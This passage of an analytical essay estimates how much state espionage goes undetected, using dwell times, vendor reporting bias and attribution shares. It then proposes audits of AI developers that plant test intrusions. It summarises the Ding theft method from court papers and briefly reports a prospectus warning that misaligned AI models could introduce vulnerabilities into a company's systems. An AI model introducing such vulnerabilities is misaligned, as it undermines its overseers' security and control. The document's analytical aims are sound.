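The inference is reasonable but is still an extrapolation. Pollsters make a similar one when they treat people who answer only after the third reminder as stand-ins for those who never answer. An attack may have surfaced after three years because the intruder stayed long enough to make a mistake. Someone who copied one folder and left the same night may escape discovery because they weren't there long enough to make one. The delay also runs until the first media report, so it includes any time when the victim or a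 government knew about the attack and kept quiet. Part of the delay for state attacks may therefore reflect secrecy rather than poor detection. For technology firms, the bias probably runs in the same direction, but its size could be quite different.

### Which cases security companies publish

Much of what the public knows about state intrusions comes from security companies, which choose what to publish. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. They argue that companies publish mainly to attract customers, and so prefer cases with a new technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. If so, company reports should underrepresent attacks on activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely pay for expensive security.

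Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed an attack on civil society groups, and 22 made it their main subject. Spies might seldom attack these groups, so the low share doesn't prove that companies neglect them. The reports on APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence, are better evidence of neglect. Civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of APT28's phishing campaigns and 36% in another, yet only 15 of the 57 company reports on the group mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

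The choice of cases also affects which governments appear to be responsible. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a government, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases (88%). The independent centres named one of those three in 6 of 17 cases (35%), and the other governments they named included Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. These numbers are small, and the centres have their own preferences, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge, so 35% isn't the true share either.

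Large technology firms are prominent victims and good customers for security companies, so they probably get more coverage in those companies' reports than activists do. A start-up with no security budget probably gets about as little coverage as a charity. Any count based on these reports is also likely to understate spying by governments that are not rivals of the United States, where many of the security companies and their customers are.

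### Why dwell times cannot reveal the hidden share

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and the discovery of the intrusion. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intrusions that nobody ever finds have no dwell time, so they cannot affect the median, however many there are. The espionage figure therefore does not show that half of all espionage is discovered within 122 days.

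A simple model shows how little we can learn from the delays. In world A, defenders discover 15% of the intrusions still under way each month, and another 1% end unnoticed. In world B, these two figures are swapped. In both worlds, nobody discovers an intrusion after it has ended, and 84% of the intrusions under way at the start of a month continue into the next.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
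| Intrusions | 160 | 2,400 |
| Discovered in month 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Discovered in month 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Discovered in month 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Discovered in month 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Discovered later | 75 | 75 |
| Never discovered | 10 | 2,250 |
| Share never discovered | 6% | 94% |

Investigators in the two worlds would have identical files, with 150 cases and a median delay of four months, close to Mandiant's figure for espionage. If defenders discover a share *d* of current intrusions each month and a share *e* end unnoticed, then

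share eventually discovered = *d* / (*d* + *e*)

The delays depend only on the sum *d* + *e*, which is 16% in both worlds. More cases would let a researcher estimate that sum more precisely, but not split it into its two parts.

Economists have made this mistake with cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Studies of discovered cartels found that about 15% ended each year, and many later authors took this as the yearly chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, showed that this figure is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, including a quarrel among its members. The chance of getting caught could be anything from just above zero to 15%. A brief to an American appeals court had cited such studies as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, but Harrington and Wei say the data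 give no basis for any such share. Harrington admits he made the same error in earlier work.

They also found that if every cartel has the same chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery, discovered cartels last as long on average as all cartels do. The same is true of the intrusions in both worlds above. So even if known intrusions are a representative sample, they don't show how many others there are.

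In practice, intruders differ, which can bias estimated durations in either direction. If some are harder to detect than others, the known cases overrepresent those whom defenders find quickly, and the average stay of all intruders is longer than these cases suggest. But if some intruders leave sooner than others, many short visits end before anyone notices, so the known cases overstate the average stay. In most of Harrington and Wei's cartel simulations, the resulting error in average duration was below 20%, though it reached 34% in one. These results offer little reassurance about espionage, because every simulated cartel had some chance of discovery, while some spies may have almost none.

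Changes in the median dwell time are hard to interpret too. Mandiant links the rise from 11 to 14 days to attackers' growing skill at evading defences, and to the number of cases involving spies or North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false pretences. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Such a change in the mix can raise the median even if no type of intruder stays longer.

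Better detection can also raise the measured dwell time. If firms start searching equipment they had never checked, they may find intruders who have been there for years. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, describe a related effect. When the authorities get better at catching cartels, the least stable ones break up at once, and the cartels discovered over the next few years are the longer-lasting ones. A longer dwell time may therefore mean either that spies are hiding better or that firms are finally finding them.

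### Recent years look too quiet

Slow discovery also distorts comparisons between years, because some recent intrusions that firms will eventually discover are not yet in the data. EuRepoC (2026), a European research project that records cyber incidents, reported that incidents in the EU were less intense in 2025. It used its database as of 3 February 2026, so espionage that began in late 2025 had only a few months to be discovered.

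Suppose spies carry out 100 intrusions in 2024 and 100 in 2025, spread evenly over each year, and that firms will eventually discover all of them, with a median delay of 122 days. If firms discover a constant share of the remaining cases each day, researchers counting known cases on 3 February 2026 will find about 96 from 2024 but only 65 from 2025. Espionage will seem to have fallen by a third, although the number of intrusions stayed the same.

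The effect is much smaller for crimes that surface quickly. With a median delay of 14 days, 99 of 100 intrusions from 2025 would be known by early February. If there were 100 state and 100 criminal intrusions that year, state intrusions would then appear to be 40% of the total instead of 50%.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing the recent count by the share of cases that normally surface within that time. In the example, 65 divided by 0.65 gives the correct total, 100. In *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022) used a more elaborate model to correct for reporting delays in cyber loss data and found that the number of incidents was growing faster than the raw counts suggested.

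The correction works only if the delays stay the same. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research that found data breaches were taking progressively longer to surface. A researcher who used the older, shorter delays would overestimate how complete the recent data are and correct them too little. The method also doesn't add intrusions that nobody will ever discover. In world B, a perfect correction for delay would produce 150 cases and still miss the other 2,250.

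### Correcting the state's share

The attribution share, the part of known incidents that investigators blame on a state, varies greatly by source. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), classed 5.9% of the activity it recorded in the EU in 2025 as espionage by state-linked groups. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, which covers the EU's own institutions and the organisations around them, gives 38% for espionage and gaining access for later use. Foreign intelligence services have good reason to target EU institutions over the average European organisation. The two agencies also count different things, and more than half of ENISA's total is ideologically motivated activity, much of it activists overloading websites.

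Differences between industries are just as large. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found an espionage motive in 21% of breaches in education and 15% in manufacturing, but 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare. Verizon warns that reporting rules can affect such comparisons. American laws, for example, require organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. A hospital that loses patient records must therefore disclose the breach whoever was behind it, while a manufacturer that loses a design may not have to.

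The shares can also change abruptly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the espionage share for manufacturing rose from 3% to 20% between Verizon's 2024 and 2025 reports. A rise that large in one year is probably due partly to changes in which cases reached Verizon, though foreign services may also have become more interested in manufacturers.

The state's share of known incidents is too low if defenders discover state intrusions less often than criminal ones, a problem that also affects the Australian cost estimate. Correcting the share doesn't require the actual discovery rates, only their ratio:

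*k* = share of criminal intrusions discovered / share of state intrusions discovered

If criminal intrusions are *k* times as likely to come to light as state intrusions, the true ratio of state to criminal intrusions is *k* times the known ratio. Leaving out the activists, ENISA's figures amount to 59 cases of state espionage and 293 financially motivated cases per 1,000 recorded. The known state share of these 352 cases is about 17%. If *k* is five, the 59 state cases are multiplied to 295, against the same 293 criminal cases, and the state share is about 50%.

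Investigators may also make the opposite mistake and blame states too readily. Security companies get more attention for exposing a foreign intelligence service than for exposing an unknown gang, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to have been breached by a state. ENISA also notes that criminals, activists and states increasingly use similar tools, which makes it harder to tell them apart. The last column of the table shows the split if criminals were behind 20 of the 59 cases classed as espionage, which leaves 39 state cases and 313 criminal ones.

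| Criminal intrusions are more likely to be discovered by a factor of | State share if all attributions are correct | State share if 20 of the 59 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 17% | 11% |
| 2 | 29% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 67% | 55% |

With 20 wrong attributions, the two errors cancel out when *k* is about 1.6, and the published 17% is correct. If *k* is higher, 17% is too low. Investigators can also mistake spies for criminals, especially because ENISA saw a resurgence of state-linked groups hacking for money. Such mistakes would mean the true state share is even higher.

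Researchers should correct the attributions before adjusting for discovery. Otherwise, if *k* is 5, they would multiply the 20 criminal cases by five and count them as 100 state intrusions. Nobody has measured *k* for attacks on technology firms. Researchers could make a first estimate from files leaked or seized from a foreign service and from a criminal gang, by checking what share of each group's victims had discovered the intrusion.

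## Can a few AI developers be studied as a population?

Crime surveys rely on large numbers of similar households and similar crimes. There are perhaps a dozen leading AI developers, they differ greatly, and foreign governments target them individually. A researcher can't draw a useful random sample from such a small group, but could in principle examine every member.

### The public record

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technologies. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from a *New York Times* report that Fortune (2024) summarised. The company did not suspect a foreign government. It is not publicly known how OpenAI discovered the intrusion or how long the intruder had access. A confidential survey could have found the case during the 15 months before the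 report, because the company already knew about it.

Court papers give much more detail about Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied text from confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he used this method to take more than 1,000 files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but the method helped him avoid immediate detection.

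On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, this time from China, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads on 29 December, 19 months after the first one. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, but nobody had had a reason to look for it. If a researcher had surveyed Google in mid-December, the company could honestly have described the case as an employee's misuse of a personal account.

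A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria had earlier ruled that the law does not require a government to have sponsored the theft (Courthouse News), so prosecutors failed even a fairly broad test of a state link.

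Ding's theft convictions stand, although he is appealing. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are for trade secret theft, which does not have to involve a state. A count of economic espionage convictions would have included this case in January and removed it in August.

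Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If he was right, the delay is more worrying, because a careful spy would probably have gone undetected for longer at the same company. But one case is not enough to estimate an awareness rate.

More recent accusations mostly concern the use of AI products. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese AI labs of illicitly taking the capabilities of its model Claude (Starks, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*). Developers can do this without breaking into anyone's network, by training one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. It would be a state intrusion only if the access was unauthorised and the lab was acting for a government. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes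 suspected state-sponsored groups that used Claude in cyber operations. Counting these cases as intrusions would inflate the total, because misusing Claude is different from breaking into Anthropic.

None of these cases is a confirmed state intrusion into an AI developer. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no intrusion has happened, because Google took a long time to discover a theft by its own employee.

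### What developers say about intrusions they may have missed

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to their business. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the risks related to China include cyber threats.

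Of the passages Nolan discusses, the closest to an admission about undetected intrusions is Anthropic's warning that it could lose visibility into its own operations as Claude writes more of its code. The company adds that misaligned behaviour by the models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". The warning is about Anthropic's own AI rather than spies, but a company that understands less of its own code would probably find it harder to notice an intruder.

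Even a company's direct statement that some intrusions may have gone undetected would not help with an estimate, because it would be equally true of a company with no hidden intruders and one with ten. As in a survey, details of the company's logs and its last search for intruders would be more useful.

Developers' security policies can be more informative. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy set a standard of protection against most attackers, including criminals and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. If a company does not aim to stop a certain kind of spy, its failure to report one is weak evidence that there were none.

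### What does not carry over from crime surveys

In the German IAB survey, 15.5% of establishments in information and communication had a confirmed attack over five years, as did 22% of those doing research. Applied to twelve AI developers, these rates would give two or three victims. The OpenAI and Google cases make two, but the match is a coincidence, because the survey includes ordinary crime and most of the businesses in it are of no interest to a foreign intelligence service. An insurer with thousands of clients can use an average because many of the errors cancel out, but there is no reason to expect that with twelve firms that spies have picked individually.

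Crime surveys also treat burglaries in different towns as largely independent, but AI developers share suppliers, so one intrusion can affect several of them. According to the indictment, Google leases part of its data centres to other companies, which train their own AI models there. In 2023, a single stolen Microsoft key exposed the email of 22 organisations.

Suppose each of ten developers has a 20% chance of a state intrusion in a given year. If the risks are independent, there is an 11% chance that all ten escape. If the only way in is through one supplier that they all use, that chance is 80%. The expected number of victims is two in both cases, but a year without any victims is strong evidence that the risk is below 20% in the first case and almost no evidence in the second.

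Discoveries of espionage at different developers are also linked. The White House has committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. One warning could therefore reveal the same campaign at all three firms, while a smaller developer receives no warning.

Anonymity is another problem. A survey report can safely mention a theft of chip designs at one of 15,000 German establishments, but if it mentions a theft at an AI developer, readers will have only a few firms to guess from. Even if the report gives only a total, a count of zero or twelve out of twelve firms reveals every firm's answer.

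Criminologists sometimes protect people with randomised response, in which chance determines some of the answers. Each firm tosses a coin in private. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still estimate the total. If *Y* of twelve firms say "yes", the estimate is

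number of affected firms = 2 × *Y* − 6

The coin tosses alone give this estimate a margin of error of about six firms, or half the population. With 1,200 firms, the margin would be about 5% of the population.

Researchers also need to decide what to count. Ding's theft is measured as more than 1,000 files in the indictment, "thousands of pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and hundreds of documents in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It could also be counted as 14 charges or as the seven convictions that remain. Some inconsistency in units is tolerable in a large survey, but with a dozen firms, a single case counted by file would outweigh all the others. Counting affected firms avoids this, though it treats the loss of one design as equal to the loss of an entire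 model.

### What ten clean inspections would mean

Suppose an outside team inspects ten developers and finds no intruder at any of them. If a share *p* of such firms has an intruder, and the team has a chance *s* of finding each one (its sensitivity), the chance of ten clean results is

(1 − *s* × *p*)¹⁰

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. If inspections find every intrusion, the limit is about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. If they find only 30%, the limit rises to 86%.

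| Share of intrusions that inspections find | Upper limit for the underlying rate | Most firms, of the ten, that could have an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 0 |
| 90% | 29% | 1 |
| 50% | 52% | 4 |
| 30% | 86% | 8 |
| 20% | 100% | 10 |

The middle column suits a reader who treats the ten firms as a sample from a wider group, or as evidence of a continuing risk, and wants to know how likely an intrusion is at a similar firm. A government may care more about these particular ten. If inspections were perfect, ten clean results would mean that none of the ten has an intruder, with no sampling error. The last column gives the largest number of affected firms that would still leave at least a 5% chance of ten clean results.

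Both limits assume that the team's chance of finding one intruder doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. If one foreign service uses the same hidden method at all ten firms, the team will probably find every intruder or none. If the team has a 30% chance of recognising the method, it has a 70% chance of getting ten clean results even though every firm has an intruder.

Repeating the inspections each year would help less than it seems. Five years of clean results would make 50 inspections, which would lower the limit to about 6% if inspections were perfect and 19% if they found 30% of intrusions. But these figures assume that each year's results are independent, and a team that can't recognise an intruder in the first year will probably miss the same one in the next four.

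### A study of every developer

A feasible study would begin with a rule for which firms to include. Anthropic (2026) has proposed regulating the largest developers, using as one threshold more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Researchers could adopt a similar threshold and fix the list before inspections start, so that nobody can drop a firm because of its result. Chinese developers would probably not admit inspectors whom Western governments trust, so the study would cover only part of the industry.

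One outside body would inspect every firm on the list using the same procedure. For each firm, it would answer two questions about the past twelve months. Did anyone copy a model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) without authorisation? Did anyone copy other confidential technical information without authorisation? Anthropic's proposal counts unauthorised copying of weights as a critical safety incident, so the first question could use a definition that at least one developer already accepts. Ding's theft would count only under the second. Inspectors would record the evidence for a state link separately, so a later court ruling would change that entry but not the count of thefts.

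The inspectors would need to search for dishonest employees as well as hackers. Looking for foreign malware would not have exposed Ding, who used his own work laptop and files he was allowed to see. Comparing file transfers with travel and door records might have exposed him. In December 2023, a colleague was scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China, which Google discovered only when it reviewed the security footage.

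To measure how much the inspectors miss, testers could plant three intrusions at each firm, at least one of them based on Ding's method. To imitate Ding, an employee who knows about the test would copy decoy documents into a notes application and upload them as PDFs.

Ten firms would give 30 plants. If the team found 27 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 98%. Finding no real intruders would then put the upper limit for the underlying rate between 26% and 35%. If the team found only nine plants, the interval would be about 15% to 49%, and the upper limit would be between 52% and 100%. The main finding would then be that the inspections don't work well enough for anyone to rely on a clean result.

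Shared suppliers, such as cloud companies, would need a separate inspection. Otherwise inspectors could count one intrusion at a supplier as several at its customers, or the inspectors at each developer could assume that someone else was checking the supplier.

The body would publish only pooled results, after a delay. It could give the number of affected firms in bands, such as "none to two", so that a total of zero would not reveal every firm's answer. It would also publish how many plants it found and how many firms refused. If two of twelve refused, both could have an intruder, which would add 17 percentage points to the top of the group's range.

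Developers may be more willing to take part if their rivals have to do the same. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus, thezvi interprets Anthropic as accepting embedded evaluators (outsiders working inside the company) but wanting further measures only if they apply across the industry. Those measures concern the pace of AI development, so this is only indirect evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a search for spies.

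### Secrecy, legal exposure and cost

An inspection body with access to every leading developer would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. It could reduce the risk by leaving all logs and copies at the firms and taking away only its answers and test scores. Using several teams, so that no inspector saw every firm, would also improve security, but it would make sensitivity harder to measure. With three teams and 30 plants, each team would be tested on only ten, and a team that found nine would have a confidence interval for its sensitivity of about 55% to nearly 100%.

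Security agencies might also object that publishing the results would help the spies. If a service had intruders at five developers and read that inspectors had found two, it would know that the other three were undetected. Delaying publication and reporting ranges instead of exact counts would make this harder to work out. The service would also notice when it lost access to two firms, so publication would add little to what it already knew.

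Legal exposure is a harder objection. A company that learns of a serious theft may have to tell investors, and customers may sue. Some firms might therefore prefer not to know, like the two telecom companies whose lawyers reportedly told staff not to look for Salt Typhoon. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using the inspectors' findings if the firm fixed the problem by a deadline. This protection would have to exclude intrusions the firm already knew about, or the firm could use an inspection to escape liability for them. Lawmakers could also make participation compulsory, so that firms couldn't avoid bad news by refusing. Without either measure, the firms with the most to hide would probably not take part.

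The objection about cost is much weaker. If inspecting and testing one firm cost $5 million (an invented figure), ten would cost $50 million. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, the inspection would equal half a percent of that budget. The firm would also lose some of the time of its security engineers, who are the hardest staff to replace during a real intrusion. Inspectors could spread their visits over the year and pause whenever the firm had an emergency.
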